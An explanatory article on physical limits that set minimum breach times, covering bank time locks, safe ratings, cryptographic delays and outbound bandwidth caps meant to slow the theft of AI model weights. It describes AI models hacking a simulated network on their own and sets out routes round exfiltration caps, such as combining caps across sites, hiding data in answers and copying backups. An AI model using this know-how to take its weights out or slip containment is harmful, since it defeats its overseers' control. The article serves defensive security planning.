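# Physical floors on breach time: containment delays that do not shrink with attacker intelligence

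## What a physical floor on breach time is

A physical floor on breach time is a minimum duration for an attack that is set by a physical limit, regardless of how much the attacker knows. Breach time is the time from the start of an attack until the attacker has what the defender was protecting. A data link with limited bandwidth can impose such a floor, as can a shipment that takes days to arrive.

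Physical floors matter for the security of artificial intelligence (AI) because much of computer security depends on attackers not knowing something, such as a password or a flaw in a program. An AI system far more capable than the people defending against it, or a group of people using such a system, could plausibly discover these things very quickly. Neither could send data through a cable faster than the cable's capacity allows. How much a defender can rely on this limit depends on details such as whether there is a second cable and who controls the speed of the first.

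### The bank time lock

Banks faced a version of this problem in the nineteenth century. By the 1870s, according to the collector's history *A brief history of the time lock industry*, locks had become good enough that few burglars could open a safe before its owner came back in the morning. Robbers turned to kidnapping someone who knew the combination and forcing them to open the safe. Better locks didn't prevent this, because they still opened for anyone with the combination.

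The remedy was the time lock, a clock mechanism inside the safe that blocks the bolts until a preset hour. While the clock runs, nobody can open the door, even with the right key or combination. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* recounts that bankers at first disliked a lock that shut them out along with the thieves, and changed their minds only after a run of kidnappings of bank managers in the late 1860s. Sargent & Greenleaf brought out the first commercially successful model in 1874, for about $400.

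In May 1875, a gang tried to get past one of these locks at the National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. The bank had installed the time lock on Tuesday, and that Friday night masked men broke into the home of its cashier, Frederick Deland. The gang's leader marched him to the bank and had him open the vault's ordinary lock, but the bolts did not move. The leader also tried and failed, and on the way back he asked what day the bank had put the time lock on. The gang tied up the family and left with some bearer bonds from a desk. The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington’s 49th Regiment volunteers* draws its account from a letter Deland wrote within days of the break-in.

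Eight months later, a gang robbed a bank in Northampton, in the same state. That bank's vault needed a key and a combination, and the gang had secretly copied the key in November. According to Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*, the robbers began questioning the cashier by 1:20 in the morning, caught him giving a false combination, got the true one, and set off for the bank just before four. They took $1.6 million in cash and bonds. The combination had delayed them for a little over two and a half hours, but the delay would have been only a minute or two if the cashier had given in at once. In Great Barrington, by contrast, Deland's cooperation made no difference to when the vault would open.

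The two kinds of delay are easy to confuse from outside. In September 1876 the outlaw Jesse James's gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, where the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted that a time lock prevented him from opening the safe. The safe was unlocked. According to OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history by the US banking regulator, the robbers believed him and never tried the door. They killed him and took $26.70, leaving $15,000 behind. Their false belief protected the money, which they could have taken by pulling the handle.

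Even a real floor just postpones the loss, so it helps only if the defender notices the attack and stops it before the time is up. In March 1950, five gunmen held 17 employees of a bank in Long Island City, New York, until the vault's time lock opened as designed, then took $64,000, according to the newspaper report *New York Bank Robbery*.

### Calculating the floor

A few terms make the idea exact. A *route* is one way of reaching the protected thing. The *required quantity*, Q, is what must pass along a route, or what the attacker must do there, for the attack to succeed: for a stolen file, the number of bits in it. The *capacity*, C, is the highest rate at which the route can carry that quantity. The time T that an attack takes along the route then obeys

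T ≥ Q / C

Time locks are a slightly degenerate case of the formula. The required quantity is the hours left on the clock, and the rate is one hour per hour. Robbers who arrive ten minutes before opening time therefore face a floor of ten minutes, however long the vault has been shut.

Data links are the more useful case. Sending a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) over a link of 10 gigabits per second (10¹⁰ bits per second) takes at least 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The same thief sending the same file over a link of 1 megabit per second (10⁶ bits per second) would need at least 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

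The relation is an inequality because a real attack also involves getting in, finding the file and perhaps sending it slowly enough to avoid notice. A more skilled attacker spends less time on these steps and gets closer to Q/C, but no attacker can finish faster than Q/C while Q and C stay the same. This makes the calculation useful when nobody can say how capable the attacker will be. The defender can assume the attacker has every password and can exploit every software flaw except those that give control over the link's speed, and still calculate a minimum breach time.

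That number belongs to one route, however, and attackers choose their route. Breach time is the time along the fastest route that is open:

T(breach) = the smallest T among all open routes

Suppose a data centre limits its main outside connection to 1 megabit per second, and its managers believe a breach would take at least 93 days. They have forgotten, as has everyone else, that a contractor once installed a maintenance link of 10 gigabits per second. The floor for the whole site is therefore 13 minutes, and slowing the main connection by a further factor of a thousand would not change it. If a third route has no meaningful limit, like the unlocked safe in Northfield, the site has no floor. The hard part of calculating a floor is knowing that the list of routes is complete, and a very capable attacker is especially likely to find a route the defender missed.

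A thief can also combine routes by splitting the file. With ten separate links of 1 megabit per second, sending a tenth of the file over each takes a little over nine days. In the formula, such a combination counts as one more route, with the capacities summed. The delay on a time lock cannot be split this way, so adding robbers does not shorten the wait.

### Why model weights are an unusual secret

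Discussions of breach time most often concern protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

RAND (2024), a US research organization, focused on the theft of weights because so much of a model's cost goes into them, including computing, training data and improvements in method. For the computing alone, RAND cited a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and pays only for the computing needed to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill, but might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. A stolen copy runs without the restrictions and monitoring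 that the developer applies to its own customers, which is the main worry for public safety if the model is capable enough to be dangerous.

Weights are also very large. RAND described the leading models of 2024 as reaching terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. It counted this size as an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Most other valuable secrets are much smaller. RAND notes, for example, that an engineer can leave a company with a model's architecture in their head. The table gives Q/C for secrets of three illustrative sizes.

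| Secret | Size | Minimum time at 10 gigabits per second | Minimum time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 26 billionths of a second | a quarter of a millisecond |
| A design document | 1 megabyte | 0.8 milliseconds | 8 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |

No tolerable limit on a working connection would usefully delay the theft of an encryption key, but a limit that people could conceivably live with would delay the theft of model weights by months, at least on paper. As RAND also notes, commercial models have to be available online to their users, so a company cannot simply disconnect the machines. Most uses of a model, though, do not require anybody to read out the full weights. The data that legitimately needs to leave the building is mostly the model's answers, which are much smaller than the weights, so a cap on outgoing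 data is worth considering.

### Safes with ratings in minutes

Safe makers have long stated protection as a length of time. The class names in the American standard, UL 687 (ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes*, 2011), include the minutes. A TL-15 safe must withstand an attack with tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. Class TRTL-60X6 adds cutting torches, lengthens the test to 60 minutes and extends it from the door to the whole body; TXTL-60X6 adds explosives. The minutes are "net working time", which runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes a TL-30 test in which two testers share 30 minutes of this time. A real burglary would take considerably longer from start to finish because of pauses and changes of tool.

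Each of these ratings holds for a particular set of tools. TL-30, for example, doesn't measure how long a safe resists a torch. Tests of the same length can also differ in difficulty. For gun safes, which fall under a different standard, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* lists three levels of attack, and the second and third both last ten minutes. The third is harder to pass because the testers have more advanced tools and need a hole of only two square inches, rather than six, to fail the safe.

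Europe's standard puts the tools into the formula. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which adopts the European text of 2012, computes a resistance value as follows:

resistance value = (minutes of tool use × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

The coefficient is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes would make discovery more likely. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, carry and operate, including the knowledge needed to use it well. One minute with a tool of coefficient 1 and basic value 0 gives one resistance unit. The highest grade of safe needs 1,350 units against complete access. That would take 1,350 minutes with that tool, but only 135 minutes with a tool of coefficient 10, or slightly less once its basic value is counted.

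The European testers have the manufacturer's drawings and plan the attack they expect to give the lowest score, so the result does not depend on keeping the design secret. The permitted tools do affect it, as does a rule that no more than two people work on the safe at once. The testers also disable any time lock, so the score covers only the route through the metal.

A safe rating is not a physical floor in the strict sense. A data link's capacity is a property of the defender's equipment, whereas the capacity of a safe is the speed at which the attacker's tools get through the door, and a more inventive attacker may bring a tool that no tester had. A given steel door presumably has some true physical minimum opening time, but it could be far below the rated time, and the tests do not measure it.

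Ratings capture fairly well how much breach time depends on the route. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* gives three ratings for the US government's Class 5 vault doors, measured in one person's labour: 20 hours against surreptitious entry (which leaves no trace), 30 minutes against covert entry (which leaves traces that only an inspection would find) and 10 minutes against forced entry. A spy who needs the theft to stay secret therefore faces 20 hours of work, while someone who does not mind leaving a wrecked door faces 10 minutes, perhaps less with help.

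### Three questions for any mechanism

The cases so far suggest what to ask of any measure that is supposed to buy time by physical means.

1. *What must pass?* This fixes Q. The answer may be smaller than it looks, since a thief who can make do with a compressed or partial copy of a file has less to send.
2. *What sets the maximum rate?* This fixes C. It may be the defender's own hardware, the attacker's tools, or a clock. Where it is the attacker's tools, the figure is an estimate about the attacker and can go out of date.
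3. *Who or what can change that rate?* A time lock sits inside the door, so once the door is shut nobody outside can reach the clock, though the employee who sets it in the afternoon could set it for too few hours. A limit of 1 megabit per second may be no more than a setting on a 10-gigabit link. An administrator can then raise it, and so can anyone who has stolen the administrator's password, at which point the 93 days become 13 minutes. If the installed equipment is incapable of more than 1 megabit per second, someone has to go to the building and replace it.

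## Which delays a cleverer attacker can shorten

The Northampton robbers' wait depended on how soon the cashier gave in, but nothing the Great Barrington gang learned could have hurried the time lock. Delays in computer security differ in the same way, though it is often harder to tell them apart. An attacker may have to search for a way in or carry out a very long calculation. A delay may also rest on engineers' belief that a device cannot do something, or cannot do it quickly, or on a limit set by a law of physics or mathematics. Greater intelligence directly shortens searches but cannot change these laws, and its effect on delays from calculations and devices falls in between.

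### Searching for a way in

An intruder usually has to find a flaw or mistake that gives access to a company's network, then another that leads further in. How long this takes depends mostly on how good the intruder is at finding them. The search has no useful physical minimum, since someone who already knew the whole path could follow it in minutes.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published figures on how fast this delay is shrinking. The institute had three OpenAI models try, without human help, to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built to date. Zero Energy had stronger controls than an earlier test network and lacked the weak path planted there for models to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

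GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

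The median delay fell by nearly two-thirds from one model to the next. An attacker with more money can shorten it further by running searches in parallel. One who started twelve copies of GPT-6.2 Astra at once, and had the same luck as the institute, would have broken in after 5 hours 18 minutes for roughly $2,000 in total. Nobody was monitoring for intruders in this test, but twelve at once would presumably be easier to notice than one.

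The hours are a poor guide to breach times at a real company, mainly because Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to spot intruders and respond, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they effectively began with a foothold, though without login credentials. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users, which left fewer ways in but less to navigate. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

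A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it improved on Sol much more at finding a way in than at staying hidden.

If a system has no flaws that an attacker can use, even an extremely capable attacker will find none, and the defender has closed that route rather than slowed it. But defenders rarely know whether their system is free of such flaws, so when they calculate breach time against a far more capable attacker, they should count the search for flaws as taking no time.

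### Doing a long calculation

Encryption typically relies on a calculation that would take an attacker too long. Here the required quantity Q is the number of operations the attacker's best method needs, and the capacity C is the number of operations the attacker can run per second. The attacker can therefore shorten the delay with a better method, better engineering or simply more computers.

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the messages. In 1991 the company behind the scheme published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record from 2020 was the factoring of RSA-250, an 829-bit number. This took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), spread over tens of thousands of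 machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored*. Hall reports in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that set the record, expected the next number, RSA-260, to take roughly three times as much computation.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. Lu used the same method as the 2020 team, the number field sieve, and an optimized version of the same open-source program, but moved the heavy parts of the work to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, with help from Cognition's AI coding agents. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's technical account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu estimated the cost at about $414,000 and said that sieving, the longest stage, had become about ten times cheaper than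 the previous public state of the art.

The new record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with the company's AI model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the run used idle GPUs. The table's figures for the run's length and computing come from *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

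| Number | Size | Factored | Computing used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days (about 13 GPU-years) | about two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | ten days |

These records came from better engineering of a known method, which alone probably won't break the 2048-bit keys now in common use. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that, with the same method, a 2048-bit number is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. The record took 30 GPU-years, so a 2048-bit number would take about 10¹² GPU-years. That is a thousand years on a billion GPUs, or a century if efficiency improved another tenfold.

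The larger uncertainty is whether someone will find a faster method, because nobody has proved that factoring must take this many steps. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper attacks on older 1024-bit RSA keys, though not on 2048-bit ones, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently. Schemes designed to resist quantum computers also rest on unproved assumptions. On November 30, Anthropic published theoretical attacks on some of these schemes, according to *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026). The cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai said the work would not threaten today's encryption, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s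 cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026).

### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, once set out to build a time lock from arithmetic. In April 1999 Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and designed it to take about 35 years. The task was to find

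2^(2^t) mod n, with t = 79,685,186,856,218

The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by the 2048-bit number n and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder, for about 80 trillion squarings in all. Unlike the factoring behind the records, this job does not go faster with a thousand computers, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Rivest's *Description of the LCS35 Time Capsule Crypto-Puzzle* (1999) explains the estimate. A computer at the time could do about 3,000 squarings a second, and at that rate the puzzle would have taken more than 800 years. Rivest assumed that the solver would switch to a faster computer every year, and chips would become about 13 times faster by 2012 and perhaps another five times faster by 2034.

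Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer in Belgium, found the answer in April 2019 after computing for about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. He averaged roughly 720,000 squarings a second, or 240 times the 1999 rate. Another team, led by the engineer Simon Peffers, was weeks from finishing a run that needed only about two months. It used a programmable chip with a circuit designed for fast squaring, which ran at about 5,000 times the 1999 rate.

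Rivest's count of the squarings in LCS35 (Q) held up, but his forecast of their speed, and so his guess for C, did not. He overestimated clock speeds, expecting about 10 gigahertz by 2012, when ordinary processors never got far past 4. But processors and software came to do far more of a squaring in each clock tick.

Even Q depended on a secret, the two prime factors of n. Anyone who knows them can skip nearly all the squarings and get the answer almost at once, which is how Rivest could check a solution without waiting 35 years. A method for factoring 2048-bit numbers would therefore have opened this time lock too.

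### Trying every key

There is one calculation for which physics seems to give a very large minimum. Many encryption systems use a 256-bit secret key, and if no better method exists, an attacker has to try the possible keys one by one. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ of them. (RSA keys are longer but weaker for their length, because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure. According to *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key of the try-them-all kind.)

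The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If trying a key erases at least one bit, then trying them all takes

E ≥ 2²⁵⁶ × kT ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun would need about 3 × 10²² years to put out that much energy, or about two trillion times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through the search, and cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would cut the energy by a factor of about a hundred, but neither helps much.

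The result depends on three assumptions, and the first is that the computer erases bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by running every step reversibly. Landauer's limit would then set no minimum energy for the search. Nobody has built such a machine at a useful scale.

The second assumption is that no attack is much faster than trying every key. For AES-256, the most common cipher with keys of this length, the best published attack that works on any key is only about three times faster (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, 2011). After decades of effort by cryptographers, that is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no faster attack exists, and a far more capable attacker might find one.

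Finally, the calculation ignores quantum computers. Using Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, a quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps. If each step erased one bit, the minimum energy would fall to about 10¹⁸ joules, or roughly three days of the world's electricity. The remaining obstacle would be time, because the steps have to run one after another. At a billion steps a second, they would take about 10²² years. Splitting the work among machines helps much less than in an ordinary search, because a hundred machines are only ten times as fast as one.

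A 256-bit key is probably safe from exhaustive search, however intelligent the attacker. But an attacker who can copy the key from a computer's memory doesn't need to search for it.

### What engineers believe about a device

The claim that a computer cannot send radio signals relies on a model of the computer, a description of what its parts do. Such models leave out properties that do not matter in normal use. The device still has those properties, and an attacker may find a use for them.

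Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe an example in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. To find a design, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm tested its designs on a real circuit board rather than in a simulation. One successful circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. It used the board's metal tracks as its aerial.

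A simulation of the transistors and their connections would not have included the computers across the room, so it could not have produced this design. The algorithm had no built-in information about radio. It arrived at the design by testing the real device, which an intelligent attacker with access could do much more purposefully.

Security engineers have had similar surprises, the best known of which is Rowhammer. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) showed that a program's heavy use of one part of a memory chip could change data in a neighbouring part that the program had no permission to alter. The setup error in Zero Energy was a more ordinary mistake of the same sort, because the network the institute had built was different from the one it thought it had.

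A device's unintended abilities also have limits. The circuit board could pick up a radio signal, but not one too weak to detect. These abilities have maximum rates too, and for some covert channels (paths that carry information though nobody built them to) the maximum is very low. Because a device model may omit some of these abilities, a delay based on one is an estimate, and the true minimum may be much shorter. Defenders can improve the estimate by measuring the real device and by choosing simpler devices, which are easier to model correctly. For example, it is easier to be sure that a cable carries no data if someone has removed it than if a programmable switch is supposed to have turned it off.

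### Limits set by laws

Claude Shannon proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that every communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. For a channel with bandwidth B (the range of frequencies it carries), signal power S and random noise of power N, that maximum is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

With a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, the channel capacity C is about 10 megabits per second. No method of encoding the data, known or unknown, can do better. An attacker who controls the transmitter could increase the signal's power, but a thousandfold increase would only double the rate.

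The other famous limit is the speed of light. A message from London to New York takes at least 19 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to hinder a thief.

On their own, laws like these tend to give very short delays. Suppose a defender knows only that a computer uses 10 watts of power and sits at room temperature. If bandwidth were unlimited and all 10 watts reached a receiver, Shannon's formula would allow up to P/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²¹ bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte could be sent in about two billionths of a second.

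The same is true of LCS35. If each squaring requires a signal to cross a circuit one millimetre wide, the speed of light alone makes 80 trillion squarings take about four and a half minutes. The rest of the planned 35 years came from the limits of actual computers. Long delays usually depend on both a physical law and the properties of particular equipment, such as the bandwidth of a cable, and an attacker may be able to change those properties.

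### Can anything be proved safe against a superior intelligence?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro see such limits as grounds for optimism, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is physically impossible or prove a false theorem. They therefore want people to build AI systems, and the hardware to run them, with mathematical proof that both meet human requirements. Writing such proofs has always been slow, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of it. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple program can check each step.

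Critics have objected mostly to the link between the proof and the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a model, and that models of physical systems are incomplete. For example, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that the code of the operating-system kernel seL4 matched its specification, on the stated assumption that the hardware worked correctly. That assumption is false in a computer vulnerable to Rowhammer, so the computer can behave in a way that the specification rules out even though the proof contains no mistake.

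Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, make a broader version of the point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a much more intelligent opponent to win partly by using features of the world that people do not understand well. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky gave the example of sending plans for an air conditioner a thousand years into the past. People there could build it and would still be surprised when cold air came out, because it relies on a physical law they had not discovered, the relation between pressure and temperature.

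To a large extent the two sides are talking about different kinds of delay. Tegmark and Omohundro are right about laws, and their critics don't need to dispute this in the argument about computers. The evolved radio obeyed Shannon's formula, as does every covert channel. But the critics are right that "this computer cannot transmit" is a claim about a device, and that assuming this in a proof does not make it true. Tegmark and Omohundro seem to accept much of this. Both co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, and the paper lists a "world model" as one of the three parts that any such guarantee needs.

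How good a model has to be is still in dispute, and a defender may not need a complete one. For example, knowing a cable's bandwidth and the greatest signal power it can carry might be enough to limit how fast data can leave through it, whatever the computers behind it are doing. This approach seems more promising for simple equipment than for a data centre full of programmable chips, and data might also leave by another route.

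## Capping outbound data to slow the theft of model weights

An outbound cap, also called an egress bandwidth limit, restricts how much data may leave a facility per unit of time. The main difficulty in protecting model weights this way is that a popular AI service has to send out terabytes of text, so its owner cannot set the cap very low.

### How a cap works

The operator routes all outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights through a single exit and removes every other outgoing connection. A device at the exit lets through a fixed number of bits per second, or per day, and holds back the rest. It does not examine the data, so it does not need to distinguish legitimate responses from pieces of a stolen model. Incoming data, such as customers' prompts, does not count towards the limit.

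If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the exit passes at most 100 gigabytes a day, stealing them would take at least ten days. An intruder who controlled every server behind the exit could encrypt the weights or hide them inside ordinary-looking answers to customers (steganography), but neither would shorten the theft, because the cap applies to all outbound data, whatever it contains.

This floor holds only if the capped connection is the only way out, the intruder cannot raise the cap, and every copy of the weights is behind that connection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may also keep encrypted backups on another system. A thief who copied one of those would then need to steal only the small key that decrypts it.

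### From a proposal to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worked out a detailed version of the idea in 2024. He estimated about a 25% chance that a cap could, fairly cheaply, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security to take the weights. He gave about 60% to a weaker claim, that limiting uploads and compressing the model's answers would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. These are rough guesses, because Greenblatt was not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the subject.

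Greenblatt's main reason for optimism was economic. If a company's best model were processing vastly more text than it had been trained on, the company would probably do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected the text a model handles to exceed its training data by at most a factor of ten or a hundred. The training recipe then considered efficient used about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), and he concluded that the numbers of tokens and parameters might be roughly similar. The upper end of his range is 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is less reassuring. But a model reads most of those tokens rather than writing them, and text it only reads does not have to leave the building.

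Greenblatt also tried the calculation for GPT-6, which did not yet exist. He assumed that its weights would take up 100 TB and that it would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. If compression could reduce each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would total 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. That rate was optimistic, since Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in a small experiment for the proposal, but his results suggested that reaching a tenth of a bit would need further measures.

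Greenblatt later became less hopeful because AI companies, particularly OpenAI, had started to release smaller models that do more computation for each answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte each, that is 100 GB, a tenth of what he had assumed for GPT-4, so a thief could take it in a tenth of the time. He thought the change was less damaging than it looked because much of these models' output is reasoning that customers don't need to receive.

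Anthropic announced outbound caps in May 2025 as part of a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The company described them as preliminary. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present its caps as an example of a strong guarantee, but the company did not publish the limit, and outsiders cannot calculate how long the caps would delay a theft without it.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) makes a cap mandatory for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the most important operations of the world's most capable hackers. It assumes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connection. Control SC-7(10) requires hardware that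 limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the limit holds "even if attempts go undetected".

Under SC-7(10), each organization chooses its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. According to the draft, the control rests on the assumption that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". An organization for which this is false needs a different control.

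The assumption is easier to meet in the draft's main case, a company whose models do research for the company itself. If its researchers needed only 10 GB a day from a 3 TB model, stealing the weights under a cap of that size would take 300 days. The assumption is much harder to meet for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

### How much text has to leave

In a hypothetical example from Rinberg and colleagues, a service sends out 1 TB of text a day and its model is also 1 TB. A cap just high enough for the text, about 93 megabits per second, would let the whole model out in about a day. A link of 1 megabit per second would delay the thief by about 93 days but could carry only about 1% of the text.

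In practice the cap also needs room for busy periods. If U is the average legitimate traffic and the cap is h times as high, then

T ≥ Q / (h × U)

With h = 2, the one-day minimum falls to 12 hours if the thief uses the entire cap. That would block responses to customers, who would presumably notice. A thief who used only the spare capacity would still need a day.

The delay from a cap depends on the ratio of model size to normal traffic, which can be lower for a small operation than for a large one. For example, a team might run a publicly available model with its own private adapter, a small file of changes, perhaps 10 to 200 MB, that specializes the model for its work. An informal estimate for a group of about 20 AI safety researchers put the text they received from models at 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day. A cap at that level would delay the theft of the adapter by roughly 20 minutes to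 7 hours.

By 2026, the leading models were probably larger than 1 TB. Elon Musk put his company's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 at 6 trillion. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, their weights would take up between 1.5 and 6 TB. Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte model weights" in a February 2026 risk report. A range of 1 to 10 TB seems reasonable for models of this class.

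Traffic had grown too, though the estimates are looser. Google's models were processing about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of these were output and each took two bytes, the output was 200 TB a month, or about 7 TB a day. The same assumptions give about 1.7 TB a day for OpenAI's developer API in October 2025, excluding ChatGPT. Google's total had doubled in the two months before July. At that pace, it would have grown 16-fold by March 2026, which would mean over 100 TB of output a day, but growth that fast may well not have lasted.

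At the July 2025 rate, Google's models would have taken eight months to produce as much text as Greenblatt's 8 billion books, which he had chosen as an obviously enormous amount of writing. The models were still far smaller than the 100 TB he assumed for GPT-6.

If Google served this traffic from ten data centres (a guess), each would have sent out between 0.7 and 11 TB a day, depending on growth since July. If we round this to 1 to 10 TB a day per site, the minimum time to steal a model of 1 to 10 TB from one site is between 2.4 hours and 10 days. One day is still a fair central estimate. The minimum could be longer for a company's best model, because these totals include the output of smaller models. The company could run its best model on separate servers with their own outbound connection, and set the cap to fit that model's answers alone.

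### When the traffic leaves from several sites

Large AI services run from many data centres, each with a complete copy of the model. Suppose that k sites share the traffic equally and each has a cap of U/k. An attacker who controls m of them can take a different part of the weights from each, so the theft takes at least

T ≥ (k × Q) / (m × U)

For a 3 TB model and 7 TB of traffic a day split evenly across ten sites, each site's cap is 0.7 TB a day. An attacker who controls one site needs at least 4.3 days to copy the weights. An attacker who controls all ten needs just over 10 hours, the same as if a single site handled all the traffic.

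Splitting the traffic therefore helps only if the attacker cannot get into most of the sites. That is risky to assume, because a company's data centres tend to run the same software, and a flaw that opens one may open the rest. If the attacker is far more capable than the defender, it is safer to assume they can use the combined caps of all the sites.

If a fast connection links two sites and one has a weaker cap, or none, the weights can leave from there. Thiergart and colleagues rule this out by keeping each enclave within a single facility and forbidding direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a hand-carried drive.

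An attacker who holds several enclaves can still combine their caps under these rules. The rules also burden a defender that wants to train one model across several sites, which normally involves constantly exchanging large amounts of data. According to the draft, such training might be infeasible under its rules. One speculative option in the draft is a form of training in which the sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery.

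### Compressing the text

A company can lower the cap without sending fewer answers by compressing each answer inside the data centre and expanding it outside before it reaches the customer. With a compression ratio of r, the cap can fall to r × U, and the minimum theft time rises to Q/(r × U). A thief can compress the weights too, but weights are generally harder to compress than text.

Language models compress text well because they predict it well. If the sender and the receiver run the same small model, a token to which that model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to send. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit. The small model has to run outside the cap as well as inside, so it must be one whose loss the company can accept.

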